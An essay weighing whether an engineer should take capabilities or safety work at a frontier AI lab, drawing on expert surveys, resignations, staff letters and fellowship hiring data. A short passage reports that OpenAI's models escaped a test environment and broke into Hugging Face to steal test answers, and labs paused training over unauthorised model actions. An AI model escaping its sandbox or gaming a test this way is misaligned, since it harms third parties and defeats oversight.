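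Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He believes that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with what we know now. But he thinks a frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, sharing the evidence and supporting the right regulation. He tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing these things when they would significantly hurt its business.

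He also thinks it can be right to work at a harmful company if one's own work there does good, and his examples are colleagues who work on safety. In a footnote he says that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, unless their own work pushes in a different direction. This helps the case for Ruth's safeguards offer. The infrastructure job would push in the same direction as the company, so to defend it on his terms she would need to believe the company does more good than harm.

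OpenAI's history suggests that employees can influence a lab when many of them act together, but that a few senior safety staff may not be able to. In 80,000 Hours' account, Sam Altman returned as chief executive in 2023 after the board had fired him and employees had threatened to leave. A few months later, several senior members of the company's superalignment team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised their work 20% of its computing power but reportedly never delivered it. The company dissolved the team after they left.

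A more recent test is the public statement "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of several labs released on 28 July 2026. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

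By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). On the day of publication, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi quotes. The copy of that day's list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes Carlsmith, several chief scientists and a number of people on OpenAI's pretraining teams. So at least some of the engineers who do the kind of work Ruth is considering still worry about where it leads and will say so publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within about a day.

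This is weak evidence that employees can change what a company does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, so the staff weren't opposing their bosses. They addressed their request to the government, and the companies gave up nothing at the time by agreeing with it. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own model training, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach.

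The letter's mild wording probably attracted more signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, complained that the letter played down the risk. thezvi replied that it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signers. If he is right, Ruth can't tell from the number of signatures how many of her colleagues would support a demand that cost their employer money. Even with the mild wording, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names.

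In another staff letter from 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. If an employer turned down such a contract because its staff objected, that would be much better evidence of staff influence than an endorsement of a request to the government.

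### How the job might change her

Ruth's plan to learn at the lab and use her skills for safety later works only if she still wants to do safety work then. Expert 4, who is undecided about capabilities jobs in general, describes someone who joins a lab to learn, befriends its researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. This person eventually agrees that the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 1 has noticed that people at these labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that wishful thinking and conformity are a significant part of the reason. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely at companies that take the risk somewhat seriously, but still counts the possibility as a downside.

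"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't show how common this is. The signers kept their concern or acquired it at work, but about 96% of staff at the three labs didn't sign on the first day. Some of them may have stopped worrying, while others may never have worried or may not have seen the statement. Expert 4 favours taking a capabilities job to gain skills only if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and continues to read about it. Expert 1 would be most excited by a researcher who spends some time at the labs and some time outside them.

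Money could also keep Ruth at the lab after she thinks she should leave. 80,000 Hours says some people experience their pay as "golden handcuffs", partly because many companies reward employees for staying longer. If Ruth gets used to living on her full salary, the nonprofit's offer may soon seem impossible to accept, whatever she thinks about AI. Expert 10, who favours these jobs, also tells people to keep asking themselves whether they could still switch to work more exclusively focused on doing good.

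Equity adds a conflict of interest, because an employee who persuades the company to delay a dangerous model may lose money. In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said that his equity barely affected his decisions, and that his social environment and high-status job were stronger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict but decided to accept the equity, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and family, though he may give it up later.

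Even if Ruth keeps her values, the share argument, like replaceability, reduces the good she can claim along with the harm. Her influence on colleagues would outweigh the harm only if it were unusually large for her position. Expert 4 would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior, and would oppose it for a junior. Expert 10 thinks ordinary employees can act as part of an organisation's conscience, but should spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer. Ruth would become a high performer in the infrastructure job by making training much faster, so the more weight her objections carried, the harder it would be for her to say that her work changes little.

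## The view that engineers should not add to capabilities work

Experts 3, 5 and 9 in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* would tell Ruth to turn down the infrastructure job. They think companies are learning to build powerful AI much faster than anyone is learning to control it, so faster capabilities progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Her share of that progress may be tiny, but on the invented figures used earlier it would cause about 3,000 expected deaths a year, or 1,500 if the lab would have done half of her work without her.

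Expert 3 grants that someone inside a lab learns about the technology and can influence colleagues, but thinks the harm of bringing dangerous AI sooner completely outweighs these benefits. If conscientious people all refused capabilities work until someone had a better plan for alignment, their refusal might also change the culture of the field. Each one who joins a lab weakens that effect, even if the total number of engineers stays the same.

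Expert 3 also argues that some safety problems take a long time however many people work on them. In one example, a problem would take 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study and 10 years with one, and someone would destroy everything five years after the first AGI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half, so they would run out of time if AGI were less than ten years away. Expert 3 uses the example against people who say that real alignment work has to wait for more capable models.

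Expert 5 is blunter, saying that nobody has a plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world. Expert 5 therefore thinks it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models or code, or make AI companies look so profitable that other people start them, but would accept engineers working for an AI company that stays behind the frontier, keeps its research closed and doesn't draw more people into the field. Expert 3 would similarly tolerate capabilities research by a team that focuses on alignment, already refuses to publish, and could tell when a system was unsafe to deploy. Ruth's lab would probably keep her code secret, but its products would still advance the frontier and attract investors, so it wouldn't meet Expert 5's conditions.

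### Whether choosing safety counts twice

Expert 9 says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because she delays AGI and speeds up alignment work. But by the earlier formula for a harmful job, Ruth's refusal slows the field only if some job along the replacement chain stays empty or goes to someone less capable. Expert 9's claim would apply best if labs hired everyone who met their standard, as Kuhn says some firms do, because the lab would then have one fewer engineer.

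Even then, the two effects are unlikely to be equal. On the averages worked out earlier, each year Ruth worked at a lab would move the labs forward by about 20 minutes, while each year she worked in safety would add about eight hours of the field's effort. Suppose her refusal to work at a lab delays AGI by the full 20 minutes. The safety field gains that time in addition to her eight hours, so her impact rises by about 4%. For her impact to double, a minute of delay would have to be worth 24 minutes of the field's effort.

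Delaying capabilities by a minute may well be worth more than a minute of safety work, partly because it gives governments longer to act. If Expert 3 is right that some problems take a long time to solve, hiring more researchers can't make up for a lost year. Expert 9 is also thinking of top researchers and engineers, who might speed up a lab by much more than 20 minutes, though their talent would also make them more valuable to safety. For an engineer like Ruth, most of the case for choosing safety comes from the value of the safety work itself.

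Expert 9 advises people to look at the team and the type of work as well as the organisation. Some companies with a bad reputation for capabilities work have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams making AI more powerful. Ruth could follow this advice by refusing the infrastructure job and still taking the safeguards job at the same lab.

### Rogero's case against joining any frontier lab

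Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would advise her to take neither. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he writes that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at one, and that he always says no. The labs mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and he thinks none of them is on track to keep superhuman machines compatible with human life. He also criticizes most of their safety work, because it helps a company keep scaling up its models, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard problems. He then answers five arguments for joining.

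Some people say that labs are the best place for alignment research because they have the newest models, the computing power and the talent. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark work, but he expects labs to use safety results to advance capabilities whenever they can. A researcher who discovers something important might also be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

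Others hope to raise the alarm from inside. He sympathises, but thinks labs will share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. He also thinks a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and so might wait for evidence that would convince outsiders until it was too late to matter. He sees even less hope of changing a company's direction. An employee would have to gain influence, keep her own views, push the whole organisation to act against its economic incentives and survive the backlash.

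Rogero tells engineers who want the experience that anyone good enough for a frontier lab to hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere. Ruth's nonprofit offer suggests he is right in her case. Other engineers say they worry about safety more than whoever would otherwise get the job. Rogero points out that this argument works only if they would improve safety without being any better at capabilities work than the runner-up, and he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

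The strongest objections in the comments concern safety teams. One commenter asked how the labs could align their AI without people who know how to do it. Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably apply a reliable alignment method if outsiders published one. He also doubted that, if Anthropic's alignment researchers advised against training the next model, the company could keep following their advice for long.

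Another commenter accused him of selective fatalism, arguing that if the labs have even a 20% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, a person who raises it to 20.01% has done something extraordinary. A third commenter asked what harm might come with that gain. Suppose that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving the problem, and that the two efforts succeed or fail independently. The lab's extra 0.01 percentage points matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. But if the lab also speeds up enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, that loss matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, which takes away the same 0.002 points.

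Nobody knows any of these probabilities. The commenters disagreed about them because one expected successful alignment to look much like ordinary machine-learning work, which the labs are good at, while the other thought the labs were only pretending to try. Both were arguing about people who join a lab to work on alignment. Ruth would find it much harder to defend the infrastructure job with the 20.01% argument, because that job would speed up the lab without directly improving its chance of success.

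In comments elsewhere, Rogero is less absolute. He supports many kinds of alignment research. He thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is probably worthwhile even if some of it helps people train smarter models, but that attempts to automate AI research aren't worthwhile at all. He has also become somewhat more favourable to having a few competent, safety-minded people at the major labs, though he still probably wouldn't send one more researcher to Anthropic.

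### Whether lab safety research does net harm

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) extends this view to safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Remmelt thinks safety researchers can't keep up, because they are looking for general methods to contain models while other engineers keep making those models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Safety techniques can also help the company turn models into products, and findings about dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas. Under competitive pressure, managers can move the researchers to work they never signed up for. A visible safety team also helps the lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

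If containment is hopeless, safety research at a lab is a waste of time, but not necessarily harmful. Remmelt argues that it does harm by making the company look safer than it is, so that governments and the public are slower to restrict it. One commenter replied that outsiders can barely tell a strong safety team from a weak one. This is a good objection in Ruth's case, because the lab would have a safeguards team to show politicians whether or not she joined. She would add very little to its reputation, but any improvement she made to its classifiers would be real.

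Remmelt's argument is more convincing as an objection to a whole team than to one more member. It also assumes that nothing the team learns could later support a slowdown. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a frontier lab's safety team, argues that people there can see how companies build and release these systems, and so can better predict what comes next. An outside regulator would find that knowledge useful.

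### Harm that someone else would do anyway

Even if Ruth were fully replaceable, many people would think she shouldn't help build something she believes might kill everyone, just as she shouldn't shoot the man in 80,000 Hours' hitman example.

MacAskill responds to this kind of objection in his defence of taking lucrative but controversial jobs in order to donate the money. His examples of controversial careers include petrochemical engineering, jobs in the arms industry, and speculation that disrupts the price of wheat. He doesn't defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as hitman, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. Before relying on his defence, Ruth would have to decide whether building AI is closer to petrochemical engineering or to something worse, and her own fears make the petrochemical comparison harder to accept.

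According to the harm-based objection, taking a controversial job is like killing one patient to transplant her organs into five others. MacAskill thinks this is the wrong comparison if the harm would have happened anyway. He prefers the philosopher Bernard Williams' example of Jim, who can save 19 people by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Nobody ends up worse off, and even Williams, who used the example to criticise utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably kill that person.

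The man in the hitman example would also have died anyway, but shooting him first helps nobody. Jim's choice is defensible because 19 people survive. "Someone else would do it" removes one reason against taking a job but is not a reason to take it, so Ruth would still need to point to some good she would do with her salary, her skills or her influence.

She also can't assume that she would do no more harm than the runner-up. MacAskill allows some extra harm if it is a side effect that she foresees but doesn't intend, provided the good is much greater. He compares this to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. Killing 100 civilians to save 101 wouldn't be justified. If she would do less harm than the runner-up, he thinks the job can be right even without extra donations, just as it can be right to divert a runaway train from five people towards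 one.

His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. Ruth's employer would pay her to make training more efficient, and she would be unlikely to keep the job for long if she made it less efficient, so her case is closer to the bombing than to Schindler's.

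However, Ruth's work would endanger the same people her donations were meant to protect, so she would not be sacrificing one group to save another. For the petrochemical engineer, MacAskill asks what the people most at risk would want her to do if they were well informed. In Ruth's case, those people might well want her to take the job if her donations to safety reduced everyone's risk by more than her work increased it. They would not have that reason to want her to take it if she kept the money or gave it to something that didn't reduce the risk.

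The integrity-based objection concerns Ruth's own commitments. In another of Williams' examples, George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic person will take the job and produce more of them. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but replies that many people choosing a career, especially young graduates, have no deep commitment against the best-paid jobs. Others, he argues, oppose an industry only because of the harm it does, and they would be wrong to refuse to join it if joining would let them prevent more harm. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for his uncle's capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Karl Marx.

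Ruth can't use the first reply, since her worries about AI are the reason she is agonising over the choice. Engels might be a model for her, but only if she gives the money away. MacAskill admits that wealthy colleagues can corrupt someone's ideals, and suggests announcing the plan publicly or signing a legal deed to donate. If Ruth wouldn't sign a deed, she is probably closer to George than to Engels.

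A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, and a critic who doesn't would both object if Ruth sped up the lab much more than the runner-up would have and did little good in return. If she is fully replaceable, the consequentialist can object only to side effects, such as the example she sets, while the critic thinks she would still be taking part in a wrong. They can also disagree about whether donations make up for harm.

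Critics make a good point that if a thousand engineers reasoned this way, each could be right that the lab would replace her, yet together they would staff the whole project. A consequentialist can answer that Ruth should also count her effect on whether others refuse, which is Expert 3's point about culture. That effect could be substantial if she refused publicly along with many colleagues, but it would be close to zero if she quietly declined one offer.

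### Careful labs, later speed-ups and good faith

Some people join a frontier lab because they want a careful company to stay ahead of careless ones. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours said that a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Expert 9 calls acting on this view extremely irresponsible. Expert 3 adds that if several teams each think they are careful, the fate of the world depends on the team that is most mistakenly optimistic.

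The argument justifies Ruth's infrastructure work only if her lab is willing to give up some of its lead when safety requires it, and if she can help it pull ahead without pushing its rivals to speed up by as much. The record from 2026 is mixed. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would put safety before speed when the two conflict. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Stopping after an accident shows some care, but a careful leader would also have to stop before one happened, even while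 its rivals carried on.

Another argument is that slowing AI progress now would let computing power build up for a faster and more dangerous advance later. Expert 6 similarly argues that if companies spend more on large models now, their spending has less room to jump when they get close to AGI. The world might then have longer with systems just short of AGI, so researchers could study them and governments could adapt. Expert 4 adds that if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies will be building it at the critical moment.

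Remmelt objects that computing power doesn't accumulate independently of the labs, because their demand for chips leads manufacturers to produce more. Expert 6's version also gives Ruth little support, because making training more efficient wouldn't use up any of the room for later spending and would make each later dollar go further. Expert 6 names the efficiency of training large models as the biggest category of work likely to bring AGI sooner. Expert 6 advises people to avoid such work, which closely resembles the infrastructure job, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, even if they would learn a lot.

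Expert 11 thinks the risk depends mostly on whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. If they can, they could agree on norms and stop many smaller labs from doing something rash. Expert 11 therefore thinks working on capabilities at a large lab is probably good if it makes such trust more likely. Expert 11 suggests that an employee would justify the job by honestly lowering, by 1%, her lab's estimate of the probability that a rival would betray it if the rival developed transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough.

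Few engineers could reach that threshold alone. More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. If the statement had made a 10% contribution to trust between two labs, each signer's equal share would have been less than 0.01%. A chief scientist might contribute much more. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Expert 11 tells anyone who can't judge whether they are building trust between labs to stay out of capabilities research, which would rule out most newcomers.

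### What departing staff have said

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation is the closest parallel to Ruth's infrastructure offer, quit Anthropic the day after Pachocki's warning. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

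Coxon rejected this as a gamble that no private company should take. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require measures with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He didn't claim his departure would slow either company.

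He gave up money by leaving two months before his equity was due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right. ETV Bharat reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Part of the reason must be that he had worked at both companies, and Ruth couldn't get the same attention by declining an offer. But she would be unwise to join with a plan to resign publicly, because later resignations may attract much less notice.

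Two Anthropic employees who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees worry more. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger and Marks do safety work, so they can share Coxon's fears and stay without making the choice he rejected.

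Safety staff have left too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't give a specific reason, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, a different complaint from Coxon's. Sharma's letter gives Ruth a reason to ask people on the safeguards team what happens when their work conflicts with a launch.

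## The view that safety teams gain more from an extra person

A third group would tell Ruth to take one of the two safety jobs. Based on the earlier averages, a year of her work would add about eight hours of effort to safety, compared with 20 minutes at the labs. Those averages assume that a safety team can make good use of another person, which depends on what the team lacks. People in this group agree that safety teams are short of people, but disagree about whether they most need engineers, researchers or managers.

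### The case for engineers

Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote in a November 2021 post, "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers", that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. He said several other safety organisations had told him the same.

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. He thought GPT-3 might already have some of the problems people feared in future systems, so researchers could now run experiments instead of only making predictions. Those experiments needed a lot of custom software, in some cases millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

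His test for engineers was whether they could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library. If they could, the main safety labs would want to interview them that day. (A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other programmers review before accepting.) He liked the test because it was close to his colleagues' daily work. Anyone good enough to contribute to PyTorch, a widely used library, was probably good enough to contribute to Anthropic's own code. He also hoped for a thoughtful answer to a question about AI and the future, but he didn't require machine-learning experience.

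Jones wrote that even a prototype at Anthropic needed serious engineering, so engineers were involved from the start. He thought many engineers wrongly imagined that researchers at research organisations came up with interesting prototypes and then left engineers to clean them up. To avoid that role, they applied for research posts, where employers judged them on their weaker skills.

Jones was recruiting for his employer, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. The people who replied to his post had a different experience. One self-taught programmer complained that the field called AI an emergency but seemed to want only the top 1% of programmers. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had just received 500 applications for 30 places on a training programme, and told the people it rejected that many of them seemed very promising. Ought, a nonprofit research lab building an AI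 reasoning assistant, was also hiring when it later extended Jones's claim to designers and product managers.

MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. It found that frontier labs now treat safety research and the engineering that puts it into products as separate jobs. The engineers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This takes years of industry experience, and the labs mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. That gives some support to the plan of taking a capabilities job in the hope of moving to a safety team later.

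A pull request is also weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, since AI agents can now write whole features. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Ruth's eight years of experience should therefore count for more than they would have in 2021, but a new graduate who passes Jones's test can no longer expect an interview the same day.

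### The case for researchers and managers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) draws on earlier interviews that MATS held with 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It loosely sorts the people they wanted into three types. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and use them to decide which research is worth doing. Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. Amplifiers understand the research but do the most good by managing people and projects or by communicating.

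| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs preferred Iterators because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually developed around one founder's ideas and didn't want a second person with a different vision. Growing organisations needed managers, and Ryan Kidd of MATS later told the podcast Into AI Safety that people who build the field should focus on producing more Amplifiers.

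These findings conflict with Jones less than they seem to, because many Iterators start out as productive engineers. Ruth, who has two papers and experience with machine-learning systems, is probably one. But Iterators also need judgement, because a good engineer can run an excellent experiment on a question that doesn't matter. MATS thought that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only under close supervision.

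Researchers also have to know which dangers are plausible before they can choose relevant experiments. MATS wrote in 2024 that hiring a Connector from outside the field was nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long practice. An Iterator from outside might need six months or more of training. Managers were much easier to find outside the field, but too few were moving into safety.

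By late 2025 the organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Astra, a fellowship based at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, similarly tells applicants that the field needs more people who understand its gaps well enough to take charge of whole problems and start new organisations.

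Both sets of interviews give impressions rather than counts. MATS also has an interest in finding a shortage, because it trains researchers and asks for donations. When a commenter asked how well its 2024 conclusions had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. The interviews also record what existing organisations want, which is often more help with their current work. MATS acknowledged that the field as a whole might gain more from people who set new research agendas than from people who carry out existing ones.

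### Hard to fill and hard to get

A post is hard to fill if the employer struggles to find someone it wants to hire, and hard to get if most applicants fail. A post can be both, although people often treat the two as opposites. If 600 people apply and the only two who are good enough take other jobs, the employer has rejected 598 people and the post is still empty.

*New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. Hiring managers described getting hundreds of applications for a single post, and one organisation had received 670 for a special projects job, yet posts stayed open for months. Many of the professionals came from policy, operations and communications, so the interviews are weaker evidence about research jobs.

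It isn't clear that good applicants were scarce. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage, while another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Such caution makes a post harder to get and slower to fill, even when there are plenty of good candidates.

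The best applicant can be hard to replace even when many people apply. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) compares the best and second-best applicants in randomly simulated pools. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrinks as the pool grows and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, where a few people are far ahead of the rest, as with incomes or academic citations, the gap can widen. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but is also more likely to contain someone exceptional.

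This depends on how many people the employer hires. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth of the gap between the top two. For an organisation hiring ten people, it may therefore hardly matter who gets the last place, while one hiring a single person may lose a lot if its top candidate declines.

80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs, though it suspected that ability varies a lot at the top of difficult, creative fields such as research. The gaps shrink when employers misjudge people, and shrink further if the weakest people never apply and the strongest are looking for more senior jobs. The model is better at showing that a post with many applicants can have an irreplaceable top candidate than at showing how often this happens.

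Employers also differ in what they do when someone declines an offer. Same Page's *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* distinguishes organisations that decide in advance how many people to hire and offer a declined post to the next person from those that, like the trading firms Kuhn described, hire everyone above a certain standard.

The effect on Ruth depends on how strong a candidate she is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is much stronger than the nonprofit job requires. She would do 10 units of work there, while the runner-up would do 6 there or 3 elsewhere, and there is an even chance that the nonprofit would hire nobody if she declined. Leaving aside her own alternatives, the earlier formula gives 10 − 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 8.5 units. The result is the same whether 20 or 2,000 people applied.

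Now suppose Ruth is only just above the hiring bar, and the nonprofit would certainly fill the post without her. She would do 6 units of safety work in the job, and the runner-up would do 5.8. If the runner-up would do 3 units of safety work elsewhere when not hired, Ruth adds 6 − 5.8 + 3 = 3.2 units. If the runner-up couldn't find any other safety work, she adds only 0.2.

She could also be just above the hiring bar at an employer that would otherwise leave the post empty. Then she adds all 6 units, minus whatever her supervisor gives up to train her. If that is 2 units of the supervisor's research, she adds a net 4. The employer might still be right to turn her down if it expects a stronger applicant next month.

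An organisation that says it can't find people may not be short of borderline applicants. Hundreds of other applications are also no reason for an outstanding applicant to stay away. Most people don't know whether they are borderline or outstanding until they apply.

### Applicants and places in 2025 and 2026

Safety fellowships, which offer a few months of mentored research, publish more about their applicants than most employers do. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis apparently by MATS, follows the applicants for the summer 2026 MATS programme.

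| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

*B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the same analysis, reports that 108 of the 126 accepted. It counts 1,059 people at the mentor stage instead of 804, so the middle of the table is less certain than the ends. Competition has grown quickly; *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* puts the pool at 878 people three cohorts earlier.

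The selection is also fairly noisy. In three earlier cohorts, applicants' submissions explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in their later ratings from mentors. MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. Mentors rated only the people who got in, who were probably more alike than the whole pool, so the test may be better at screening out weak applicants than this result suggests. Even so, a rejection near the bar is weak evidence of how well someone would have done, and a runner-up could easily be as good as the person who beat them.

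SPAR, a part-time remote programme, is easier to get into, especially for people who apply widely. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 the programme accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of this difference may arise because keener or better qualified people apply to more projects. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR also tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than places.

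People who get into these programmes often go on to safety jobs. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. According to *Astra Fellowship*, 80% of Astra's first cohort found full-time safety roles. Anthropic says it made full-time offers to over 40% of its fellowship's earlier cohorts. These programmes choose people who are likely to find such jobs anyway, so the figures don't show how much the training helped.

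Some future Anthropic fellows will be training for work other than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists an AI safety track, but also tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance, both of which sound close to Ruth's infrastructure job.

Safety organisations have been hiring for a wide range of posts outside the fellowships. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recently advertised for backend and full-stack software engineers, a national security specialist and its first full-time legal manager. A vacancy shows that an organisation can afford to hire and wants to, but not how many of the applicants it would be happy to hire.

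### Money, mentors or candidates

MATS concluded from its 2025 interviews that the main limit on technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise new staff. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little help and rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would take up supervision time they can't spare. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors for more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them.

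The fellowships seem to have more mentors than this would suggest. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 applications from prospective mentors for a programme with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors and 120 fellows. The number of mentors rose by 75% but the number of fellows by only 22%, so something besides the number of mentors must also limit the programme's size. MATS may have rejected some of the 115 because they weren't good enough, and some mentors may want only one fellow each.

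The fellowships don't seem to be short of candidates either, since the mentors ranked 63 people in 2026 who got no immediate offer. MATS advertises up to about $67,000 in stipend and computing power for each technical fellow in its three-month winter 2027 programme. At that rate, taking all 63 would cost up to $4.2 million, plus housing, meals and staff. More funding could probably pay for some of them.

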